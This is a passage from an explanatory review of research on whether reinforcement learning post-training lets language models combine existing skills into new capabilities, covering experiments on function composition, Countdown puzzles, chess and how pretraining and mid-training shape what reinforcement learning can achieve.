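The argument is stronger as a claim about efficiency. Without such a search, GRPO has to learn from very little feedback on long tasks. Ord cites DeepMind's Go and Atari programs as evidence that reinforcement learning can take a narrow skill far beyond human level, so he does not conclude that it can only refine existing skills. He expects the lack of information to limit breadth instead. He adds that partial credit could supply more information, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the next word of a hasty online comment.

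### Why small changes do not set a limit

A single bit of information is enough to choose between two approaches, such as writing code and reasoning in words. If one approach works twice as often as the other, that choice alone can produce a large gain. The size of the change needed therefore depends on how far the starting model is from a better approach. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Qwen models were very close, so they needed to learn little that was new, and training could get most of the available reward by changing which approach they used by default.

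Gains from so little training do not show what training would do when the model has no existing habit to draw on. A model that needs only a small adjustment for one task may still be able to learn something new for another. AlphaGo Zero also learned through gradual adjustments to its weights, and those adjustments produced almost everything the network could do. The mathematics model in Morris and colleagues' table is a milder example, since training more parameters kept improving its results well beyond the first few hundred.

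Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities "at least at the compute scales of open-source post-training pipelines". To show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else, an experimenter would have to choose a task that the starting model doesn't already know how to solve, make sure it can earn some reward, train it for a long time and find that it still fails to learn.

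## Experiments on combining skills learned earlier

The strong and middle versions of the prerequisite view differ on what reinforcement learning can do for a model that has every component skill of a task but does not yet combine them. Researchers can create this situation by teaching a model each skill separately and withholding examples that combine them. They then reward correct answers to combined problems. Only the middle version implies that the model will learn combinations that were previously out of reach.

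Even in these experiments, the starting model must occasionally combine skills correctly, because otherwise it would earn no reward to learn from (the zero-reward barrier). The most informative results therefore come from testing the trained model on problems that were too complex for the starting model, after training that rewarded it mainly on simpler ones.

### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings. One removes adjacent repeated characters, and another puts « and » around every character. Removing repeats from "aab" and then adding the marks gives «a»«b». Doing this in the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did.

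Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. They showed the model each function's code, collected the model's correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the code removed from the prompt. From then on, the model saw only the functions' names and had to remember what each one did. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other, so it had never practised combining any of the functions in the test.

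Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on chains of three or more. Mistakes on individual functions cannot explain the low accuracy on chains, since 90% reliability on each would give about 73% on a chain of three. When trained on pairs instead, the model reached 64% on unseen pairs, and its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although it had trained on neither length.

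Supervised training on the same pairs did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions. The resulting model scored only 15% on unseen pairs and never above 2.6% on chains of three. More than half of its answers to chains of three ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one of the functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

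In this experiment, the same trained model showed sharpening on easy problems and expansion on hard ones. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as base models did in many of Yue and colleagues' tests. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. A benchmark that mixed easy and hard chains would average the two patterns. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this happens in mathematics, where base models can already solve most test problems given enough attempts.

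They also tested whether the ability to combine skills carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model with basic training in both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run contained any Countdown puzzles. A model trained on pairs of string functions but without basic Countdown training failed completely.

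Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model must have the component skills first, which is consistent with the middle version. The complete failure is a little puzzling, however, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can already add and multiply small numbers. The basic Countdown training may have taught the model something else, such as how to search for an expression or format the answer.

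### Practising skills separately

In other experiments, models were much less successful at combining skills. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, using separate problems for each skill, and then tested it on problems that needed both. The separate skills often improved a great deal, and accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose little or not at all, although two pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points.

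This result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' more than it first appears to. The OMEGA runs never rewarded a combined solution, so they were equivalent to training on single string functions, which failed too. Some of the combined problems also needed more than the two practised skills. In one example, training covered the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial, and the test asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found every real root of both polynomials and looked for shared ones would wrongly conclude that they had no common factor.

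He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single skills with training on combinations of them. Their tasks used data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill problem involved one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list, and a combined problem required working out the result of a sequence of operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and did about as well on single operations as training on those alone. The results held in three models from different families and in a small test on calling software tools.

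They explain that a mistake in the first step normally ruins the final answer, so a model that gets whole sequences right must also be good at single steps. A model that is good at single steps may still fail on long sequences, because small errors add up and later steps may start from situations that are rare in single-step training. However, He and colleagues gave both models the same number of training steps, so the model trained on sequences practised many more operations.

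Rewarding combined problems does not always work either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems with three to five parts, in which the answer to each part was needed for the next. The model improved substantially if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part problems, but did not improve at all if it had covered only the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings, and conclude that, in their setting, some supervised examples of combining skills appear essential.

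Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could already solve some of the time, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. Their smaller model may hardly ever have completed such a chain. It could still have earned rewards by guessing, but those rewards would have taught it nothing about composition. Every answer is one of 11 symbols, so a random guess is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time.

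### Three regimes

Qu proposes that such conflicting results arise because models start in different states, defined by how often they produce complete solutions and how reliable their component skills are. If both measurements are high, the model is in the "amplification" regime, where reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent. If the skills are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model is "composition-limited". If both are low, it is "acquisition-limited" and probably needs more supervised training first.

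Qu tested this with problems that applied two to four digit operations, using both f and g. Some models learned only f before reinforcement learning, and others learned both. Some were then given 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The table gives results on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each. The results after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Model | Supervised training | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
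|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | f and g | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | f and g | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | f and g | 0.000 → 0.476 | 0.000 → 0.500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | f and g, 100 combinations | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.180 → 0.482 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | f and g, 300 combinations | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.893 → 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | f only, 100 combinations | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
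| Qwen3-1.7B | f only, 300 combinations | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.033 → 0.376 |

All three models in the top rows could apply f and g almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem before reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models never improved, so having every component skill is not enough. Gemma did improve. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before training, and those few successes were apparently enough to start learning. Gemma's pass@64 after training was barely higher than its pass@1, so either it solved about half the problems almost every time and the rest almost never, or the three runs had very different outcomes.

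A small amount of supervised training had a similar effect on Qwen3-1.7B. After training on 100 examples of combinations, the model succeeded on 6.4% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. After 300 examples, it succeeded on 75.1% before reinforcement learning, and the further gain came more from greater reliability on problems it could already solve than from solving new ones.

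The Qwen models' failure may partly result from how Qu taught them. Fine-tuning on single operations can teach a model to stop after one. Many of Yuan and colleagues' models failed this way before training on pairs. A model that had learned f and g from more varied text might combine them more readily.

Qu's account fits the other experiments fairly well. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs, so it had correct solutions to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model probably had almost no correct chains to reinforce until it had seen two-part examples, and the OMEGA runs did not reward combining skills.

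The account is less convincing as a method of prediction. Before training, all three models with both skills scored 0 for complete solutions and nearly 1 for each skill on the test problems, but only one of them learned. Qu explained the difference afterwards and concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills adds to what complete solutions already predict.

The component skills did make the supervised examples far more effective. After training on the same 100 examples of combinations, the models that knew only f still solved nothing, while the models that knew both operations solved between 4.6% and 54.8% of attempts. This gave reinforcement learning correct answers to reward.

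Testing skills only separately can miss a skill that a model can use in combination with others. The bottom row of the table shows that, after 300 combinations, models that had never practised g alone still scored between 0% and 1% when asked to apply it alone. Yet they used g correctly inside some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions much more common.

### Inventing shortcuts

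Llama and Qwen models learned from large amounts of text and code before these experiments began, and much of that code probably contained functions applied to the results of other functions. It is therefore hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught Yuan and colleagues' model to compose or strengthened a habit it already had. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise this objection. To avoid the problem, they trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. (They presented the study at the ICML conference as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.)

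In one experiment, a model learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw long chains of these rewrites, applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a string to one particular letter, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time did not fit within the 256-token limit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts.

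The model found valid ways to apply several rules in one step. For example, it learned to rewrite "bae" directly as "a", which combines the two rules above, and to apply separate rules to different parts of a string at once. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. After it, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

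Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, most of which broke the rules. The reward did not check intermediate steps, so a solution with an invalid rewrite could still end on the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning copies every step of a successful solution. GRPO also trains on failed attempts. If a type of rewrite appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same problem, training makes it less likely, even if some successful attempts use it.

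Reinforcement learning did not reliably discover shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row. Showing the model more reductions overall did not fix this. A model that did discover shortcuts had therefore learned more in pretraining than isolated rules, although it had not seen the shortcuts themselves.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, which they taught to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty, within 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the model also correctly applied a rule it had never seen demonstrated or needed in training.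 The rule simplifies "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, because "Y xor Y" is always false.

These are clear cases of expansion, but much of the difficulty comes from the length limit. With a limit of several thousand tokens, the starting models might have solved many of the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The demonstrated gain from reinforcement learning is a much shorter way to solve them.

### Longer problems and new structures

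A chain of four functions is longer than a chain of two but has the same structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Simon Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore distinguished longer problems from new arrangements of familiar operations. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers.

The trained models did much better on longer puzzles. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose from 0.02 to 0.68 on puzzles with five numbers and from 0.01 to 0.41 on puzzles with six. Part of this gap would close with more sampling, because the starting model was mostly guessing. If all five-number puzzles were equally hard for it, it would solve about half of them in 1,024 attempts. That would be little evidence that it could reason its way to the answer, because each puzzle has a limited number of possible expressions and repeated guessing can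 find a correct one.

To test how the model handled new structures, Park and colleagues removed from the training set every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/(B + C) + D. The model still learned to solve these puzzles, starting with the three-number form. Before training, it could write expressions with this pattern but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Training therefore seems to have taught it when to use a structure it could already produce.

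Some structures were harder than others of the same length, so how well a model combines its skills depends on their arrangement as well as on the skills themselves. Patterns such as A/(B − C/D) were especially difficult, because the model has to write "A divided by" before working out the complicated expression that follows. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered with a division of this kind, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side.

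### Chaining real mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary competition mathematics in *Composition-RL*. They joined pairs of problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, the joined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model must solve both parts but is rewarded only for the final answer.

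Training on 12,000 joined problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 30.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after training on the same number of original problems. Placing two problems side by side without linking them lowered the average to 24.8%. On chains of three problems, which neither model had practised, the model trained on joined pairs scored 69.4% and the model trained on original problems scored 40.3%. Larger models also gained on the benchmarks. The biggest gain, 11.5 points, was in a 30-billion-parameter model whose ordinary training had gone poorly and left it well behind a 14-billion-parameter model.

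Part of the benefit comes from making the problems harder. During ordinary training, the 4-billion-parameter model soon solved about three quarters of its problems on every attempt, and problems it always solves provide no training signal. Linking them makes them hard enough to be useful again. Xu and colleagues also report mainly average accuracy, which sharpening can raise. The study shows that practice on combinations helps with real mathematics, but not that it makes previously unreachable problems solvable.

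### Strategies that nobody taught

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model could find a solution method that its supervised training had left out. Some problems gave a number and a list of operations to perform, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the original number, which suits working backwards. The researchers taught one model only the forward method, one only the backward method, and one a random mixture of both, then trained all three with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

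The mixed model learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on problems that asked for the original number, little better than the 9% expected from guessing. The backward-only model did equally badly on the other type of problem. Neither model learned the method it lacked, although that method used the same arithmetic the model already performed.

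Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained models with reinforcement learning on one kind of problem and tested them on problems that looked similar but required a different approach. Accuracy on the new problems mostly stayed near zero. On one task it fell from 70% to 40%, probably because training had strengthened a method that did not work there. The models were small and the training runs short, so the results do not establish a permanent limit, but they suggest that finding a new way to solve a problem is harder than building longer chains of familiar steps.

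### Does a new combination count as a new capability?

Toy tasks let researchers control what a model has seen and check each step, which is almost impossible with ordinary mathematics. One clear success is enough to show that something can happen, and the experiments with string functions and rewriting rules each provide one. In both, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems that the starting model almost never solved in about a thousand attempts. This is strong evidence against the strong version as a general rule.

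These experiments are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in real training. The string and digit tasks also leave out a large part of reasoning, because the prompt states which operations to apply and in what order. In a mathematical proof, choosing the steps is usually harder than carrying them out. Countdown and the rewriting task do require the model to choose, so they represent that difficulty better, but both offer only a few basic operations.

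Judged by what it can do in a feasible number of attempts, Yuan and colleagues' model gained a new capability, because it learned to compose functions that it had never practised together, in longer chains than it had trained on. A sceptic could object that a model that could compute f and g already had everything needed for f(g(x)). But by that standard no computer program would count as a new capability, since every program is a combination of a few basic machine instructions.

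That conclusion would be weaker if prompting the starting model to work outwards from the innermost function closed most of the gap. Reinforcement learning would then have taught the model a useful habit, much as it taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write code more often. This would still help anyone who uses the model without that prompt, but it would be less convincing evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities.

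## Experiments that vary how much the model was taught first

In Qu's experiments, reinforcement learning on one Qwen model achieved nothing unless the model was first trained on 100 worked examples. To find out how much prior teaching reinforcement learning needs more generally, researchers have to pretrain models themselves, because the developers of most widely used models do not publish their pretraining data. They save copies of a model at different points in pretraining, or change the pretraining data, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to each version.

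### Starting reinforcement learning early

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the amount commonly recommended for a model of this size, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K's school word problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. For copies saved at 10 billion tokens or later, reinforcement learning alone, which used no worked solutions, did as well on a single attempt as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

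The result at 4 billion tokens depended on the random seed. Two runs that differed only in seed had almost identical training rewards, but one learned to solve problems and the other earned little reward on held-out problems beyond a small bonus for correct formatting. The 18% comes from the successful run. By 10 billion tokens the seed no longer mattered much. About one fifth of the pretraining data was mathematics, so even the earliest copy had probably been trained on around 800 million tokens of it.

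Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, which had already raised pass@32 a great deal, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely a side effect of the fine-tuning stage.

This conclusion is too strong. From 10 billion tokens onward, both routes ended at about the same pass@32, so fine-tuning may already have made the gains that were available to reinforcement learning. Pass@32 also shows little about large k, because it still rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it rarely solved before. Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics runs that started from base models, although the pretraining data for those models may have included many worked solutions.

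Imitation could also widen the range of problems the model solved. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem, instead of one, it scored higher at pass@8 and pass@32 than models from either kind of reinforcement learning run. However, fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

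On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone scored below the two-stage route throughout pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain, and reinforcement learning alone then matched supervised fine-tuning. About 1.1 billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so part of the benefit may have come from providing the same kind of teaching as fine-tuning, but earlier.

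More sampling did not make up for weak preparation. In a separate test on questions that the model got right in at most 8 of 64 attempts, training with 64 rollouts per question reached about the same final accuracy as training with 5.

### What pretraining loss predicts in chess

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining more precisely with chess. They pretrained models on human games written in a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving puzzles, but only when every move in the solution was correct.

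They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Within each run, pass@1 rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning. They therefore fitted the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20),

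where R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the expected score after 10²⁰ operations, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at the largest. Based on the fitted values, reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the expected score at 10²⁰ operations from about 24% to 30%. Models pretrained on more games also learned faster. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase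 in reinforcement learning.

Loss predicted scores better after reinforcement learning than before it. It explained about 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores, but 98% of the variation in the fitted scores at 10²⁰ operations. Perhaps the fine-tuned models differed in how well they had adapted to writing out continuations, and reinforcement learning removed most of those differences.

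### Dividing computation between the stages

The same formula can estimate how best to divide a fixed computation budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At the best split, moving a little computation from one stage to the other doesn't raise the score. Because the score depends on proportional changes in computation, each stage's share of the budget should be proportional to how much the score rises when that stage gets 1% more computation. If 1% more pretraining raises the score four times as much as 1% more reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning should get one fifth of the budget.

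Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as the budget grows and the best model size rises from 50 million to 680 million parameters. At 28%, a 1% increase in pretraining is worth only about 2.6 times as much as a 1% increase in reinforcement learning. The share rises because pretraining has diminishing returns. Loss falls towards an estimated floor of 0.41, while each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning keeps adding a similar amount to the score, at least over the range they tested. Several splits near the best one give almost the same score, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

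These estimates apply to pass@1. For the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 almost unchanged or lowered it slightly, and using the same computation for more pretraining often raised it more.

### Correct moves that were almost absent

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues used this to see what reinforcement learning changed on puzzles the models had not trained on. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but in other positions it reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. This helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed.

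Karan and Du's power sampling, which raises every response's probability to the same power, would not have produced these changes. Shen and colleagues found the single power that best turned the fine-tuned model's move probabilities into those of the trained model, but for a 50-million-parameter model it accounted for only about 17% of the difference.

Repeated sampling easily finds a move with a probability just under 5%, but a puzzle that needs three moves in a row, each with a probability of 4%, would take about 16,000 attempts on average. Making individual moves more likely can therefore make a whole solution practical to find, which is consistent with the middle version of the prerequisite view. With training, the models considered better moves and a wider range of them, but their lines of analysis did not get longer, and they remained poor at looking far ahead.

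### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the difficulty of every problem they gave their models. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so that lucky guesses would not count.

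On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the training problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved and had not practised. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce the same gains. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence".

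Differences in pretraining coverage could explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that pretraining data covers well, while studies that found reinforcement learning expanded capabilities tended to use made-up tasks that the data hardly covers.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model needs to have read about a subject. They used two sets of problems with the same arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally, with problems of all lengths.

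When the second setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems there. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting. The pretraining examples had never shown how to combine operations in the second setting, so reinforcement learning must have helped the model apply what it had learned in the first. This is good evidence for the middle version. The 1% threshold may not apply to other models, since a larger model trained on more text would get far more examples at the same percentage.

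### Moving some of the teaching into mid-training

Zhang and colleagues also varied how a fixed amount of computation was split between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using 80% worked better. Combining both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. Mid-training was therefore an efficient way to learn problems like those in the examples, and reinforcement learning did more to extend that ability to longer ones.

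Mid-training has helped larger models too. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20.3 billion tokens of material about using software tools, including documentation, code and worked examples of multi-step tool use. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, these models used tools better than models without that mid-training. However, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the relevance of the material and how much came from the additional training.

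### Which habits reinforcement learning strengthens

A model's earlier training also influences how it tries to solve a problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. Two collections contained solutions written as code, in recognisably different styles, and the third contained solutions in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell which collection each of a model's answers resembled.

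During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the models settled on one style, usually within a single pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of answers used one code style and 28% used another before reinforcement learning, but training made the less common style dominant because it was more often correct.

Reinforcement learning did not always favor the more accurate style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common code style in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of answers, and the other style was still more accurate. But this time the model converged on the less accurate style, and its overall accuracy fell. The favored style also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, while a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on the same three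 collections came to favor code.

These results fit the strong version well, but the task made this outcome likely. All three collections contained solutions to problems derived from GSM8K's own training set, so the model had little left to learn from reinforcement learning except which style to use. Reinforcement learning added more when the model had seen more relevant examples in pretraining. Repeating the most useful collection up to eight times gave both the highest final score and the largest gain from reinforcement learning.

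The same idea helps to explain why Qwen models often improve more than Llama models. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave a small model from each family the same reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles, and Qwen improved far more. They attributed this to Qwen already having habits that Llama mostly lacked, such as checking an answer and going back after a mistake. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, Llama could improve about as much as Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama had needed to learn the habits more than any particular solution.

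OctoThinker, another 2025 project, changed Llama's mid-training instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, Llama models trained on structured reasoning data responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. Llama's earlier failure to improve was therefore not due to a fixed limit of its design.

### Chess without enough chess knowledge

General language models are trained on far less text about chess than about mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on about 19,000 chess positions. When only the best move earned a reward, two of the three models failed completely. The researchers then used a specialised chess network to score every move by the player's chance of winning after it.

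The graded rewards generally helped, but all the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, compared with 60% to 80% for human experts. A lack of rewards cannot explain this plateau, because even poor moves now received scores that could be compared during training. Fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the plateau, and Llama's results got worse.

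Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. When asked for the board position after one to five legal moves, none of the models answered correctly. When choosing the better of two moves, the versions tuned to follow instructions were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The board test required an exact string of symbols, so some wrong answers may have been small notation errors rather than ignorance, but the choice between two moves does not have that problem.

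This is the clearest case here of reinforcement learning stalling when component skills were missing. It counts somewhat against the weak version, because progress stopped even though rewards were plentiful. But 19,000 positions is a small training set. AlphaZero learned chess from self-play without any human games, so a model can learn chess from rewards under suitable conditions. Hwang and colleagues also cite a language model that reached an Elo rating of 1788, a good club player's level, after supervised training on 20 billion tokens of games. A more direct test would first train the Qwen and Llama models on that many games, then repeat the same reinforcement learning.

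### Mixing the stages

Developers do not have to finish supervised training before they begin reinforcement learning. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, treat both as ways of making chosen text more probable. They use a form of reinforcement learning that maximises the logarithm of p, the model's success rate on a problem x. Its gradient is

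∇ log p = E[∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct],

which is the average direction that makes the model's own correct responses more likely. Supervised training uses the same rule with responses that someone else has written. A single training program can therefore mix the two kinds of data in any proportion. The method still cannot learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, but the supervised examples in the mixture can keep teaching the model what it rarely does by itself.

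Song and colleagues tested this with a 124-million-parameter model and reasoning puzzles. Some runs mixed the training stages by showing the model worked solutions late in pretraining and, in most cases, throughout reinforcement learning. The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best runs with separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training. At intermediate amounts of compute, however, the models trained in separate stages were more accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed models had forgotten less of what they had learned from general text.

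The benefits were less clear in a 0.76-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary mathematics. Mixing in up to 5% of mid-training data hardly changed its accuracy in mathematics, and larger proportions lowered its accuracy in programming. But after Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to programming, the models from the mixed runs were more accurate at it than the model trained in separate stages. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they averaged supervised and reinforcement learning updates at each step. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, averaging gave the best pass@32 but a lower pass@1 than either kind of training alone.

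### How much has to come first

How much teaching a model needs depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues' model needed only a few billion tokens of suitable text to begin improving at school word problems, but the same approach helped much less with competition problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, simple examples in 1% of the pretraining data were enough for a model to learn to solve long problems in a new setting, because it had already learned to solve them in other settings. A model seems to need enough teaching to carry out the individual steps fairly reliably and to solve some of the training problems by itself, but it does not need to have seen complete solutions to the hardest problems it will eventually solve.

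This pattern supports the middle version over the strong one. It counts less against the weak version, because none of these studies tested whether much longer reinforcement learning could have taught the missing skills. Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 training samples in each of their main runs, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games.

### Whether loss predicts results elsewhere

Shen and colleagues repeated their prediction test on a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained mainly on mathematical text. They saved 14 copies between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies with lower loss again scored higher afterwards and improved faster. The pattern therefore extends beyond chess, but all the copies came from one pretraining run. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so almost any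 measure that improves steadily during pretraining would have predicted the results about as well.

Even within chess, the formula was less accurate for the largest model. Shen and colleagues fitted it to three of the four model sizes and predicted the results for the fourth. The typical error was 4.8 percentage points when the fourth was the largest model, and between 1.3 and 1.7 points when it was one of the smaller ones.

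Predictions are harder when developers change which data they train on as well as how much. At NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, compared mid-training recipes for coding models with 30 and 120 billion parameters. Mid-training improved the models' bits per byte, a form of loss, on code and on records of agents at work. But this measure did not track the models' later results closely enough to help choose between recipes. The team measured those results after supervised fine-tuning, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They now compare candidates by running a short, fixed round of fine-tuning on each.

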